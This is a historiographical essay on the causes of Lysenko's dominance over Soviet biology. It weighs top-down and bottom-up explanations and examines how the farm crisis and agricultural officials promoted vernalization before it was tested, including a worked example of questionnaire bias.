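# Why Lysenkoism won: top-down and bottom-up explanations by historians of science

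## Lysenko's career and the two kinds of explanation

Trofim Denisovich Lysenko (1898–1976) was a Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics and, with the support of the Communist Party, drove it out of Soviet research and teaching. He rose to prominence from 1929, took control of the main genetics institutes by 1940, won an official ban on genetics in August 1948 and kept much of his power until 1964. Historians use the word Lysenkoism for both his doctrines and the political campaign that imposed them on Soviet biology and farming. They now largely agree on the main events but still dispute the cause. The Soviet government spent heavily on science and took pride in being scientific, and in the 1920s foreign geneticists admired the work of their Soviet colleagues. Roll-Hansen (2010), in *A lesson from Lysenkoism?*, asks how such a regime could abandon the most advanced theory in biology.

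### What Lysenko claimed about plants

Lysenko came from a well-to-do peasant family in the Poltava region of Ukraine. He took correspondence classes at the Kiev Agricultural Institute, graduated in 1925 and went to a remote experimental station in Azerbaijan. According to deJong-Lambert and Krementsov (2017) in *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*, his task there was to introduce beans that would grow through the winter and feed animals in early spring. This work led him to study how temperature governs plant development.

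Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn, and unlike spring wheat it needs a spell of cold to flower properly. Vernalization gives a winter cereal this cold before sowing. The farmer moistens and chills the seed, then sows it in spring, and the plant ripens the same year. This mattered in the Soviet Union, where hard frosts often killed winter crops in the field. Lysenko did not discover the effect, which researchers in the United States and Russia had studied in the nineteenth century and Gustav Gassner had studied in Germany in the early twentieth. According to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019), none of them had seen it raise yields.

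Only some of Lysenko's claims about the technique were right. Chilling does change the timing of a plant's growth, and plant physiologists still call this vernalization. He also claimed that it would greatly increase farm harvests, but by 1935 the practice had proved laborious and sometimes harmful, because the treated seed germinated less well. He later claimed, falsely, that the treatment altered heredity. Roll-Hansen (2013) insists on separating Lysenko's physiology from his genetics. Lysenko earned a small but real reputation, at home and abroad, for his physiological work of the late 1920s and early 1930s, and he promoted his ideas about heredity only from the mid-1930s. His early career is hard to explain if he is treated as a crank from the start.

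Geneticists of the time built on the work of Gregor Mendel, whose crosses of pea plants had shown that parents pass on separate units of heredity, which stay intact across generations and reappear in predictable ratios. Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory in the United States had traced these units, the genes, to the chromosomes in the cell nucleus. August Weismann had argued that what happens to an organism's body during its life does not pass to its offspring. On this view, a farmer who chills winter wheat gets a crop that ripens in the year of sowing, but its grain is still winter wheat and needs chilling again the next year. Lysenko said that the treatment could turn winter wheat into spring wheat permanently.

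That is a case of the inheritance of acquired characters, an idea often called Lamarckian after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Lysenko extended it to grafting. He claimed that when a cutting from one plant is joined to the root of another, each changes the other's heredity, much as a sexual cross would. With the help of Isaak Prezent, a Marxist philosopher who joined him in the early 1930s, he built these claims into a general doctrine that denied the existence of genes and held that changed conditions could transform a plant's heredity. He called it Michurinist biology after Ivan Michurin, a fruit breeder whom the Soviet press had made a national hero. Michurin died in 1935, and Borinskaya and her co-authors maintain that his main ideas had nothing in common with Lysenko's. Lysenko also refused to use statistics, so he lacked the usual way to tell a real gain in yield from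 the effect of a good season.

### Four phases, 1929 to 1964

Lysenko's rise began during a farming disaster. Stalin had launched the first Five-Year Plan, a crash programme of industrialization, and was forcing peasants into collective farms. Hunger followed, and the government funded agricultural research in the hope of relieving it. Early in 1929 it founded the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences (the Lenin Academy, or VASKhNIL from its Russian initials). Its president was Nikolai Vavilov (1887–1943), the country's leading plant scientist, who collected seeds in some fifty countries for breeding better crops. The academy's institutes multiplied faster than universities could train staff for them, and the party was attacking older experts as bourgeois. In the autumn of 1929 Lysenko, a peasant's son with a promising technique, received a laboratory for vernalization at a new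 institute in Odessa. In 1931 officials ordered farms to use the technique. Lysenko had his own journal by 1932. In 1935, while Vavilov was still defending him in scientific debates, he joined both the Lenin Academy and the Central Executive Committee, nominally the highest organ of the state. Vavilov lost the academy's presidency that year.

Between 1935 and 1940 Lysenko rose from popular innovator to head of leading scientific institutions. In December 1936 geneticists forced a public debate at a week-long session of the Lenin Academy. Vavilov and the American geneticist Hermann Muller, then working in Moscow, criticized Lysenko's theories and experiments, and Lysenko's side replied that genetics was foreign, fascist and useless in practice. The Politburo, the party's highest committee, then postponed the international genetics congress planned for Moscow in 1937. Lysenko became president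 of the academy in 1938, after the political police had shot Vavilov's successor. In October 1939 party philosophers heard both sides again. They rebuked Lysenko for using his offices against opponents but agreed with him that genetics was impractical. Vavilov's arrest in 1940 allowed Lysenko to take over the Institute of Genetics, which Vavilov had directed, and Lysenko's followers to become directors of two other leading institutes.

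Yet genetics was still legal. Geneticists kept some university departments and a few laboratories, schools still taught the subject, and biologists criticized Lysenko openly until 1948. After the war, the plant geneticist Anton Zhebrak asked British and American colleagues to publish against Lysenko, and the Academy of Sciences elected another geneticist, Nikolai Dubinin, despite Lysenko's loud objections. Siegelbaum's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko* reports that in April 1948 the head of the Central Committee's science section criticized Lysenko in front of party officials. It is debatable how close the geneticists came to winning. Borinskaya and colleagues think Lysenko was bound to win, because the Cold War had made anyone with friends in the West suspect and the authorities needed people to blame for a new famine. At the agricultural academy's session of 31 July to 7 August 1948, Lysenko announced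 that the party's Central Committee had approved his address, which Stalin had edited, and open opposition collapsed. That autumn alone, 127 teachers, 66 of them professors, lost their posts.

After Stalin died on 5 March 1953, Lysenko kept his influence by promising bigger harvests to the next leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, among them the heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter to the party leadership against his domination of biology. He lost the presidency of the Lenin Academy but stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser on agriculture. Genetics meanwhile gradually returned, with laboratories inside physics institutes from 1956 and a new textbook in 1963. Lysenko lost the government's protection only when the Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964. His followers kept many of their posts. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session,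 presided over the Lenin Academy from 1965 to 1978.

### Who blames whom

Top-down explanations attribute Lysenko's victory mainly to the will or ideology of Stalin and the party leadership. Roll-Hansen calls this the standard account, in which political bosses brutally overruled the scientists. Bottom-up explanations place the main causes below the leadership, in the needs of the farms, the interests of local officials, the ambitions of researchers and the conduct of the scientific community. Roll-Hansen's own account leans this way. He suggests that the leaders sincerely believed Lysenko because they trusted a scientific establishment that they had built very quickly and filled with poorly trained people. Many of those people had also absorbed a Marxist theory in which practical and political success is the test of truth. In his 2013 essay, he writes that Stalin's wilfulness is "hardly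 a sufficient explanation" by itself.

Fear and bad judgement can look the same from outside, which is a difficulty for Roll-Hansen's view and for the subject as a whole. In 1948 the wheat breeder Pavel Luk'ianenko told the academy's session that his work rested on Michurinist biology, although he had used genetic methods to breed his best variety. A historian who had only his speech would conclude that he believed in Michurinist biology.

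Five of the main accounts came out before the Soviet archives opened, which limited what their writers could know. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist who had joined the fight against Lysenko, wrote *The Rise and Fall of T. D. Lysenko* (1969) partly as a witness and partly to indict central control over science. The American historian David Joravsky, in *The Lysenko Affair* (1970), denied that Lysenko's doctrine followed from Marxist theory and pointed to backward farming and the Stalinist habit of judging ideas by their supposed practical results. Loren Graham, also an American historian, reached similar conclusions about ideology in a chapter of *Science and Philosophy in the Soviet Union* (1972). The Marxist biologists Richard Lewontin and Richard Levins, in *The Problem of Lysenkoism* (1976), traced the movement to a combination of ideological, material and political circumstances. Valery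 Soyfer, a Soviet geneticist who emigrated, described political power crushing science in a 1988 book whose Russian title means "Power and Science".

Medvedev's and Soyfer's books both appeared in the United States because a tacit ban on criticizing Lysenko lasted in the Soviet Union until the mid-1980s. In the West, Young (1978) complained in *Getting Started on Lysenkoism* that nearly everyone before Lewontin and Levins had drawn the same moral, that science and ideology must not mix. He said an American magazine had rejected his review of Joravsky's book partly because he did not put Stalin's abuse of power first.

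These writers had newspapers, journals, memoirs, interviews and the printed record of the 1948 session. They did not have the party's internal files, which historians could read in quantity only around the collapse of the Soviet state in 1991. In a 1993 article, Kirill Rossianov studied Stalin's corrections to the draft of Lysenko's address. Nikolai Krementsov, in *Stalinist Science* (1997), described scientists and officials as interest groups that competed and traded favours. Alexei Kojevnikov, a historian of Soviet physics, treated the postwar scientific disputes as rituals borrowed from party life in *Stalin's Great Science* (2004). In *The Lysenko Effect* (2005), Roll-Hansen tried to show "how bad science grew out of good", as quoted by Turney in *Why dogma into science won't go*. Some of the older writers also returned to the subject. Medvedev (2003), in a book chapter translated into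 Swedish as *Stalin och Lysenko*, reported that Lysenko and Georgy Malenkov, one of Stalin's closest lieutenants, came to the Kremlin at 10:10 p.m. on 27 July 1948 to have the address approved. Graham published *Lysenko's Ghost* in 2016. Konashev (2019), in *Lysenko Up Close but Afar*, sees a revival of interest among historians of biology in this and other books.

The archives gave both camps new evidence. They established beyond reasonable doubt that Stalin was personally involved in the 1948 ban, which earlier writers could only infer from Lysenko's announcement and the obedience that followed. They also contained many letters in which scientists on both sides asked the party for something. Krementsov (1996) drew on such files in *A "Second Front" in Soviet Genetics* and concluded that the scientific community was "not merely a passive instrument of the leadership". The files are better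 evidence of who wrote to whom, and when, than of motive, so historians still have to infer whether Stalin believed in Lysenko's biology, needed someone to blame for hunger, or wanted to discipline scientists.

### Why two kinds are too few

Lysenko's first powerful backers were agricultural officials. Aleksandr Shlikhter, the commissar (minister) of agriculture in Ukraine, promoted vernalization as a miracle technique. Iakov Iakovlev, who held the same post for the whole Soviet Union, asked Vavilov to help Lysenko with whatever he needed. Lukas Joos, in a chapter of the volume that deJong-Lambert and Krementsov edited, argues that the newspapers that made Lysenko famous were repeating the views of the Ukrainian agriculture ministry, whose officials had their own reasons for favouring him. These middle officials stood below the party leadership and outside the scientific community. Their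 support looks like a bottom-up cause because they ranked below Stalin, but they represented the state to a plant breeder who received their orders, so whether to place them at the top or the bottom is only a question of labelling.

The farm crisis is also hard to classify. Historians usually list it among the bottom-up causes, because hungry people and desperate officials wanted quick results and Lysenko promised them. But Stalin's collectivization and grain seizures largely caused the crisis, though drought made it worse, and about six million people died in the famine of 1932–33. The explanation is bottom-up if it starts with the hunger, but top-down if it goes back to Stalin's policies. The two terms do not specify how far back to trace the causes, and there is no obvious reason to stop at Stalin, who was himself facing a shortage of grain for the cities and for export, and a war scare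 in 1927.

Some causes fit neither the top-down nor the bottom-up explanation. Krementsov objects that historians had explained the affair almost wholly by domestic factors, and he gives weight to the government's turn against foreign contacts in the 1930s. This hurt geneticists because they presented themselves as part of an international science, while Lysenko advertised his native roots. The Cold War hurt them again after 1947. If Roll-Hansen is right, ideology had much of its effect further down, among scientists who had learned to judge a theory by its usefulness, even though it seems to belong at the top by definition.

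"Top-down" and "bottom-up" remain useful as rough directions, but no single verdict covers all 35 years. Each phase involved a different decision, and not always the same people. In the early 1930s the question was whether to spread a farming technique, and agricultural officials had most of the say. By the later 1930s it was who would control the institutes, and Lysenko gained control while the police were arresting his opponents. The ban of 1948 needed a ruling from Stalin, and the last phase depended on Khrushchev. A cause may be strong in one phase and absent from the next. The Cold War cannot have helped Lysenko in 1935, for example, and Stalin was dead throughout the final phase.

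It is therefore better to ask, for each phase of Lysenko's career, whether it would have happened without a given cause. The answer has to come from similar cases where that cause was missing or weaker. Olga Elina describes one in the same volume as Joos. Before the Soviet period, Nikolai Demchinsky and his son Boris proposed a new way of growing cereals in Russia that, like Lysenko's, promised to end food shortages, but it was rejected. Food shortages and a miracle method were evidently not enough to win acceptance. Elina looks for the explanation in how the scientific community behaved, though the two cases also differ in the kind of state involved.

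Asking whether an event would have happened without a given cause is a test with limits. A cause can pass it and still explain little. Without Stalin there would have been no ban in 1948, but that does not tell us why he favoured Lysenko's biology over any other. Several causes can also pass together, which is what Lewontin and Levins meant by a conjunction, and the test does not rank them. A harder problem arises when either of two causes could have produced the event alone, because then each fails the test. The Cold War and Stalin's own belief in the inheritance of acquired characters may be such a pair in 1948. In that case historians can only turn to the documents, to see which of the two Lysenko appealed to when he wrote to Stalin in October 1947 and which Stalin took up in his reply.

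## The farm crisis and the demand for quick results

The farm crisis came before any other proposed cause of Lysenkoism. It began while Lysenko was still an unknown agronomist in Azerbaijan and before collectivization had reached most peasants.

### From grain shortage to famine

In a May 1928 speech to students, "On the Grain Front", Stalin said that Soviet farmers were again sowing as much land and harvesting as much grain as before the First World War. Yet only about half as much grain reached the market, and about a twentieth as much was left for export. Small farms grew over 80 per cent of the country's grain, and the families on them traditionally ate 85 per cent or more of what they grew. Young treats the shortage of marketed grain as the real starting point of the Lysenko affair, because the government had planned to sell the surplus abroad to pay for heavy industry. After the war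 scare of 1927, building that industry seemed a matter of survival. Stalin spoke of imposing "something like a 'tribute'" on the peasantry to fund it.

The Soviet government did not cause all of its farm problems. Frost made the shortage worse. Flores (2021), in *Making Sense of the Lysenko Affair*, puts wheat losses at five million hectares in one year and seven million in the next. He blames collectivization as well as crop failure, but he dates the trouble to 1927–28, before mass collectivization began.

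Government policy caused most of the farm crisis. Officials first seized grain by force, and then the government drove the peasants into collective farms, where it could collect the harvest more easily. By 1932, 60 per cent of peasants belonged to one. Many resisted by destroying crops and killing their animals, which left fewer horses and oxen to pull ploughs. Party leaders had expected collective farms to raise yields, but Joravsky (1963) points out in *Soviet Marxism and Biology* that yields fell steeply. The state kept taking grain, so the villages had little in reserve when drought struck. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, about six million people died in the famine of 1932–33.

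The government needed more grain from these farms, but it had ruled out or could not afford the obvious ways of getting it. Higher prices would have encouraged peasants to sell, but the money was meant for industry. Modern farming would have raised yields slowly. Joravsky describes Soviet farms that still used methods common in Western Europe between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, and little of what Soviet geneticists knew was easy to apply there. Officials wanted a remedy that a poor collective farm could carry out with its own seed and labour and that would work by the next harvest or the one after. Vernalization seemed to be one. It needed water, a cold shed and many workers, and it also offered a way to deal with the frost.

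The grain shortage and falling yields set off the search for quick remedies before the famine began. In August 1931 the party ordered plant breeders to speed up their work, and that same year officials told farms to adopt vernalization. The famine then made the search more desperate.

### Twelve years or three

Breeders normally took ten to twelve years to produce a new variety. For wheat, most of that time is due to how the plant reproduces. When a breeder crosses two varieties, the first-generation plants carry two different versions of every gene in which the parents differ. Wheat mostly fertilizes itself, so in each further generation about half of these mixed pairs settle into one version or the other, and about 3 per cent are still mixed in the sixth. Until then, a promising plant may have offspring unlike itself. A field gives only one generation a year. The breeder must then compare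 the surviving lines over several seasons, because one good summer makes them all look better than they are, and finally grow enough seed for thousands of farms.

In the decree of August 1931 the party told breeders to do all this in three or four years. According to The Moscow Times, in *Unnatural Selection*, Vavilov had explained to Stalin that even with the help of genetics an improved variety would take up to twelve. But Stalin said in 1931 that the country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced nations and had to catch up in ten, a remark quoted in a New Statesman review of Simon Ings's history of Soviet science.

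In the 1920s the state had supported research without demanding immediate returns, and Vavilov's seed-collecting expeditions were the best example. Flores argues that under the five-year plans officials judged all science by whether it helped to meet the targets, and Vavilov's work soon lost its funding. Standards did change, but Flores exaggerates the effect. Joravsky dates the most varied and creative period of Soviet biology to the first half of the 1930s, the years of the decree and the famine.

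Borinskaya and her co-authors report that the geneticists promised new varieties within four to five years, less than half their usual twelve, while Lysenko promised them in two to three. An official comparing the promises saw a difference of about two years and had no quick way to find out that neither was reliable. Lysenko's figure also fit his theory. If changed conditions can retrain a plant's heredity, a breeder need not wait for the offspring of a cross to become genetically stable. Geneticists who defended Mendel's laws were in effect also explaining why the government could not have new varieties as quickly as it had ordered.

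### Joravsky's impatient officials

Joravsky's main thesis is that the officials responsible for farming backed Lysenko because they wanted higher yields and he said he could deliver them. He argues that Marxist theory had very little to do with the choice. He sketched this thesis in the 1963 essay and documented it in *The Lysenko Affair* (1970).

Joravsky's best evidence is the 1931 decree, which he read in *Pravda*. It did not mention Marxist biology, the theory of genetics or Lysenko's view of heredity, which Lysenko had not yet put forward. The party simply wanted breeders to work faster. This is an argument from silence, and Joravsky did not have access to the leaders' private discussions. But Soviet officials seldom kept quiet about ideology in public, so the omission is still some evidence for his view. The timing also supports him. Lysenko took no part in the Marxist debates about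 biology until the mid-1930s, when he already had a laboratory, a journal and a national reputation. Joravsky calls Lysenko's false reputation as a genius of farming the original and continuing source of the leaders' support.

Joravsky explains how Lysenko's reputation in farming became authority over genetics. Party leaders approved Lysenko's methods, and their approval counted as proof that the methods worked in practice. The version of official philosophy that Stalin had imposed put practice above theory, so any biological theory that Lysenko attached to his methods had to be correct. He could answer every critic by pointing to the success that the leaders had already recognized. Joravsky calls this argument perfectly circular. In his account, ideology let practical men overrule theorists but supplied none of the biology.

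Joravsky recognized a problem with this thesis. He judged that none of Lysenko's farming proposals had any real merit, which means that officials who cared about results supported a man without results for more than thirty years. He calls this the most astonishing feature of the whole affair. In the book he explains that Lysenko's school deliberately avoided rigorous tests and often presented distorted data, and that for a time successes on paper were enough for Stalin. Soyfer (2001), in *The consequences of political dictatorship for Russian science*, likewise writes that after vernalization failed to raise yields, Lysenko began to falsify his results to convince the government that he was useful. Whenever a method failed, he promised a new one.

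If this is right, the pressure Joravsky describes was largely for reports of success. An official who had to answer for a bad harvest needed something hopeful to tell his superiors, and Lysenko could supply it every year. Such pressure requires both hunger and a government that cannot, or will not, check what its subordinates tell it.

### Lewontin and Levins's combination of causes

Lewontin and Levins thought Joravsky had described the circumstances well but drawn too narrow a conclusion from them. In their 1976 essay, reprinted in *The Dialectical Biologist* (1985), they complain that he blames the whole affair on "bossism". As they read him, political bosses embraced a wrong doctrine while searching desperately for a solution to problems they had caused themselves. Lewontin and Levins argue instead that Lysenkoism came from a combination of material, political and ideological conditions,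 and that it changed those conditions in turn.

Lewontin and Levins use different conditions to explain different features of the movement. The needs of farming made people receptive to radical proposals. Lamarckian ideas, and the traditions of gardeners and breeders outside the universities, provided the content. High literacy and popular science writing turned a technical disagreement into a public one. Young communists were attacking the academies as an elite. Most senior scientists of 1930 came from the educated middle class of tsarist Russia, and many had opposed the Bolsheviks, so the state employed them without trusting them. Lysenko, a peasant's son who got most of his training after the revolution, was easy to present as their opposite. Lewontin and Levins call the result an attempted scientific revolution that failed and set Soviet genetics back by a generation.

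Young singles out peasant resistance to collectivization as especially important. Peasants slaughtered animals and destroyed crops, which deepened the shortage that made promises of miracles attractive. Their resistance probably had a political effect too. The government had just broken it by force and now depended on the villages for every harvest. An innovator who came from a village and praised what farmers knew was valuable to the government in a way no professor could be, regardless of whose methods were better.

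Young's criticism of the earlier accounts goes further than theirs. He traces their shared moral to what he calls the use/abuse model, in which science is neutral until politicians misuse it. That model, he argues, let Western readers congratulate themselves on their own science without having to ask why Soviet society wanted this particular science at this particular time. The most useful part of his essay is where he asks that question, which leads him back to the grain shortage of 1928, the export plans and the war scare. He is less convincing when he writes, in 1978, that nobody needs to hear any more about the abuse of power in a bureaucratic state, since historians had not yet seen Stalin's corrections to Lysenko's 1948 address.

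Lewontin and Levins explain better than Joravsky why a man like Lysenko appealed to so many people below the leadership, but their account is weaker on timing. Several of the conditions they cite were strongest between 1928 and 1932, and they themselves say that the cultural revolution was later aborted, yet genetics remained legal until 1948. They also had a stake in the answer. They were Marxists who used Marxist philosophy in their research, and they said openly that they would not accept its exclusion from science. An explanation with many causes suited them because it left the philosophy with only a share of the blame. This is not evidence against the explanation, but it is a reason to ask how much each cause contributed, which they do not say.

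### What the crisis leaves unexplained

The crisis explains well why officials around 1930 were eager to try something cheap and fast, but it explains less well why they chose Lysenko. Vernalization did suit the problem of frost, which was more than a coincidence. But Joravsky describes many cranks who offered the government quick routes to plenty, and an official desperate for grain could have turned to any of them or, as the Demchinskys' failure suggests, turned them all away. The fit with frost also stopped mattering once the technique disappointed. By 1935 a government that wanted only grain had good reason to drop Lysenko, but the Soviet government gave him a seat in the Lenin Academy.

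The ban on genetics is even harder to explain by hunger. Geneticists kept their institutes through the famine of 1932–33, and the ban came only after a smaller postwar famine that killed about two million people. If hunger had been enough to cause a ban, it should have done so fifteen years earlier. A ban was also not a sensible way to get more food, since closing a fruit fly laboratory added nothing to the harvest. A government interested only in yields could have let geneticists and Lysenko compete on trial plots and kept whatever worked.

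The British biologist John Maynard Smith, a former Marxist, raised a related doubt when he reviewed Lewontin and Levins's book for the London Review of Books. He agreed that the state of farming and the reactions to collectivization had contributed. But he pointed out that scientists often hold mistaken views without doing much harm, and that the harm in this case came when officials imposed those views on everyone else. He wondered whether Marxist philosophy had predisposed officials to think they had the right to do this. Whatever the answer, the need for grain does not explain why they felt entitled to settle a question in biology.

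Joravsky's circular argument fills part of this gap by explaining how an attack on Lysenko's biology came to look like an attack on farming policy, which left geneticists vulnerable from the mid-1930s. But the ban came more than ten years later, so this vulnerability cannot by itself explain the ban's timing.

### Who owns the demand

A defender of the top-down explanation can accept nearly all of this and still object that Stalin's own farm policies created the demand for quick results, so it was never a separate cause, and that calling it pressure from below excuses him. This is a strong objection. Lewontin and Levins's complaint about Joravsky even supports it, since they describe his account as one in which the bosses looked for cures to problems that their own programme had created.

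It holds for only some parts of the crisis. The leaders did not cause the frosts, the backwardness of peasant farming or the habit of peasant families eating most of what they grew. They were responsible for the seizures, the violence of collectivization, much of the death toll in 1932–33, and the deadline. A faster breeding programme could not have fed anyone in the winter of 1932, since even Lysenko wanted two years, but taking less grain from the villages or exporting less of it could have fed people. The leaders looked for a new kind of seed to get more grain without changing the policy, which makes the demand for quick results more clearly theirs than the hunger alone would.

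Stalin's government could be responsible for the demand for speed without having decided how others would meet it. It wanted fast results from everyone, and breeders, agronomists and local officials all responded with promises of their own. The leaders who caused the crisis had also chosen Vavilov to run the Lenin Academy in 1929, and they kept him there through the worst of the famine.

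## How officials spread vernalization before it was tested

Vernalization went from one peasant's field to a government order for farms across the Soviet Union in about two years. Lysenko had no power to make farms act on his claims about it, but agricultural officials did, and they used that power before anyone had tested the claims properly.

### From a snowbank to a laboratory

Lysenko's early work in Azerbaijan was ordinary agricultural research. He studied how low temperatures affected the growth of cotton, wheat, rye, oats and barley at a breeding station that belonged to Vavilov's plant institute. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, the station's head, Nikolai Derevitskii, was a prominent specialist in agricultural statistics, and he encouraged Lysenko to use a method designed by Gavriil Zaitsev, one of Vavilov's colleagues. Lysenko later refused to use statistics, although Derevitskii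 had been well able to teach him. In 1928 Lysenko published an article on the connection between cold and late ripening.

His claim about harvests rested on much less evidence. In the winter of 1928–29 he tried the method on his father's farm, burying germinating winter wheat in snow to chill it. The historian Mark Adams writes in the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Lysenko, Trokhym* (1993) that this "reportedly" led to greatly increased yields. Adams's caution is justified, because one cannot separate the effect of a treatment from those of soil and weather with a trial on one farm in one season.

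The size of any gain also depends on what the farmer compares. Winter wheat sown in spring without chilling hardly forms ears, and winter wheat that froze in the ground yields nothing, so almost any harvest from chilled seed looks large beside either. But a farmer deciding what to sow in April needs to know whether chilled winter wheat yields more than the ordinary spring wheat he would otherwise sow in the same field. A field of ripe winter wheat in August was good evidence that chilling had changed the plant's timing, but very little evidence that a farm would harvest more grain.

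In 1929 vernalization caught the attention of Shlikhter, the Ukrainian commissar of agriculture, and that autumn Lysenko got his laboratory in Odessa. Plant breeders already had a modest use for the method, and this use was what interested Vavilov. Vernalization could make varieties from different climates flower together, which let breeders cross them. They needed to chill only a few handfuls of seed, and the yield did not matter to them. deJong-Lambert and Krementsov describe how officials instead promoted vernalization as a farm technique that would raise harvests of everything from beans and wheat to potatoes and cotton, all over the country.

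The new purpose meant treating far more seed. A hectare of wheat takes more than a hundred kilograms, so for a million hectares farms would have to moisten, turn and chill over 100,000 tonnes. They would have to do this in sheds and barns, without laboratory thermometers, using grain they could not easily replace.

### The advice of 11 November 1929

Four experts gave their opinion of vernalization in the farm newspaper *Sel'skokhoziaistvennaya gazeta* on 11 November 1929. Petr Lisitsyn and Nikolai Tulaikov were experienced breeders, Andrei Sapegin was a geneticist and breeder, and Nikolai Maksimov was a plant physiologist. They agreed that the technique was promising and advised comprehensive testing before farms adopted it widely.

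Borinskaya and her co-authors suggest that the authorities' demands influenced this advice. That may explain its friendly tone, since earlier researchers had not found that chilling raised yields. But the experts also had genuine reason to be interested, because a plant that ripens sooner may escape an early frost, which could help in cold regions. Whichever mattered more, the experts attached a clear condition to their approval. The authorities ignored it and in 1931 ordered that vernalization be put into practice immediately.

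The state had the means to test vernalization, because Vavilov had organized breeding stations throughout the country and a state system for testing new crop varieties. The work would have been much the same. Many stations would have sown treated and untreated seed of the same variety side by side, along with a strip of the best local spring wheat, weighed the grain and repeated the trial for several seasons. Trials that started in spring 1930 would have produced three harvests by the end of 1932. The officials gave their order after one harvest, or two at most.

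A government short of grain may reasonably use a remedy while tests continue if it takes little labour and cannot do harm, but vernalization met neither condition. It took a great deal of labour in spring, when farms had little to spare, and badly handled seed might not sprout. An official could not have known in 1931 how serious these problems would be, but the four experts had told him how to find out. He could even have combined the order with a test by telling each farm to leave part of a field untreated.

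The treated area then grew quickly. Adams writes that farms reportedly used vernalization on many millions of hectares in the early 1930s. Farms under orders had good reason to report that they had obeyed, so the total is a better measure of how far the order reached than of how much seed farmers actually chilled.

### How farm reports can show a gain that is not there

Lysenko claimed that vernalization raised wheat yields by 15 per cent. He had no controlled experiments behind the figure, according to Memorial University's *Science & Politics in the Soviet Union*, a teaching page that also reports only marginal gains in earlier data. A Medley of Potpourri (2019), a blog, says the figure came only from questionnaires that farmers filled in. These are weak sources for a precise number, but the method they describe fits Lewontin and Levins's report that Lysenko's followers challenged both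 the use of statistics and the need for experimental controls.

A control here is an untreated strip of the same field, sown with the same variety of wheat on the same day. Without one, a farmer can compare the treated crop only with last year's harvest, a neighbour's field or his own expectations. Weather alone can make the treated crop differ from any of these by more than 15 per cent.

Lysenko did not want controls in the campaign. The order also told farms to apply the method, so a farm chairman who left a strip untreated would not have fully carried it out. The questionnaires went to the people responsible for obeying the order. A chairman who reported a loss implied that either the official method did not work or he had applied it badly, and he could expect his superiors to blame him. By the mid-1930s Lysenko was blaming failures on enemies, which made it dangerous to report them honestly.

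Testing on farms was defensible, because research stations have good soil and trained staff, and a method that works there may fail on a poor collective farm. Modern agronomists run trials on working farms for this reason, but they leave untreated strips for comparison, preferably chosen at random, and collect the results from every farm that took part.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 farms each sow one field with treated seed and a similar field with untreated seed. The untreated fields yield 800 kilograms per hectare on average, and vernalization has no effect. The two fields on a farm still differ in yield by chance, because one has better soil or gets more rain. The farms then receive a questionnaire, and those whose treated field yielded more are more likely to return it.

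| Treated field compared with untreated field (kg per hectare) | Farms | Farms that reply |
|---|---|---|
| 200 more | 20 | 18 |
| 100 more | 20 | 12 |
| No difference | 20 | 4 |
| 100 less | 20 | 1 |
| 200 less | 20 | 1 |
| Average difference | 0 | 125 more |

The 36 farms that reply do so honestly, yet they report an average gain of 125 kilograms, or nearly 16 per cent, when the true gain is zero. If the treatment reduced every yield by 40 kilograms and the same farms replied, the questionnaires would still show an average gain of 85 kilograms, or about 11 per cent.

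Sending out more questionnaires would not help. If 10,000 farms took part and replied in the same proportions, the average would again be 125 kilograms, and the larger sample would only make it look more reliable. Complete returns from the original 100 farms would be far more informative. With differences of this size, chance would seldom shift the average of all 100 by more than about 30 kilograms, so the supposed gain would disappear.

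Lysenko made the same mistake on a much smaller scale in his own experiments. According to *Stamping Out Science*, an article in *The Scientist*, he would run an experiment with just two plants and, if one died, leave it out of the results. Counting only the survivors can make a treatment that kills half the plants look excellent.

The article also reports Loren Graham's view, which Soyfer shares, that Lysenko later probably fabricated results, either directly or through other people. But the example indicates that the first claims did not require fraud. Farm chairmen could send in true figures, clerks could add them up correctly, and a commissar could sincerely believe the total. This makes it harder to decide whether an official who praised vernalization in 1932 was deceived or was deceiving others. Still, officials had chosen to apply the method before testing it and to ask for results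 from people who had reason to please them.

### Joos and the ministry's discovery

Historians long believed that Lysenko owed his rise to the Soviet press. On this view, newspapers wanted stories about clever peasants who solved practical problems that professors could not. Lysenko suited them, so they exaggerated his successes and left out his failures. His fame then won him official support and a platform from which to attack genetics.

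According to Joos, who also studied *Pravda*'s coverage of Lysenko for a thesis at the University of Zurich, Lysenko had an interesting result about the timing of plant growth, and officials at the Ukrainian agriculture ministry in effect decided for him that it was a discovery. For motives of their own, they presented it as a breakthrough for farming, and the newspapers followed them.

The events of 1929 fit Joos's account better than the older one. Soviet newspapers could praise Lysenko, but they could not give him a laboratory or order farms to treat their seed. They were also organs of the party and the state, so their journalists' enthusiasm was seldom independent of official opinion. The farm newspaper's article of 11 November offers some support too, though one issue of one newspaper is weak evidence. Editors trying to make a hero of Lysenko would hardly have printed four experts'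 advice to wait.

Joos has weaker evidence for why the officials did it. Newspapers and public statements record what officials praised, but seldom their reasons. One plausible motive is that Shlikhter's ministry had to answer for the harvest in a major grain region where frost had been killing winter wheat. A remedy that came from a local peasant's son and needed no imported machinery gave the ministry something to offer Moscow. Once officials had publicly called it a miracle, it would also have been embarrassing to admit that they had never checked whether it worked.

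The press may still have mattered a great deal later. Even if journalists only repeated the ministry, they turned a regional enthusiasm into a national reputation for Lysenko rather than for the officials who had started it. This helps explain why the disappointing results of 1935 did not end his career, because by then officials could not quietly drop the technique without also disowning a celebrated innovator. The ministry's support therefore probably explains his sudden promotion in 1929, while the newspapers' praise explains some of his staying power.

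Joos also leaves open how much depended on this one ministry. Elina, who studied the Demchinskys, concludes that the Soviet Russia of the early 1930s was doomed to adopt vernalization as a cure-all. Konashev, reviewing the volume that contains both chapters, treats Joos's as a development of Elina's approach, but the two arguments differ on how much the ministry mattered. If Elina is right, the motives of Shlikhter's officials hardly mattered, because some other office would have taken up vernalization, whereas if the ministry created the discovery, a more cautious commissar might have kept Lysenko's work in the laboratory.

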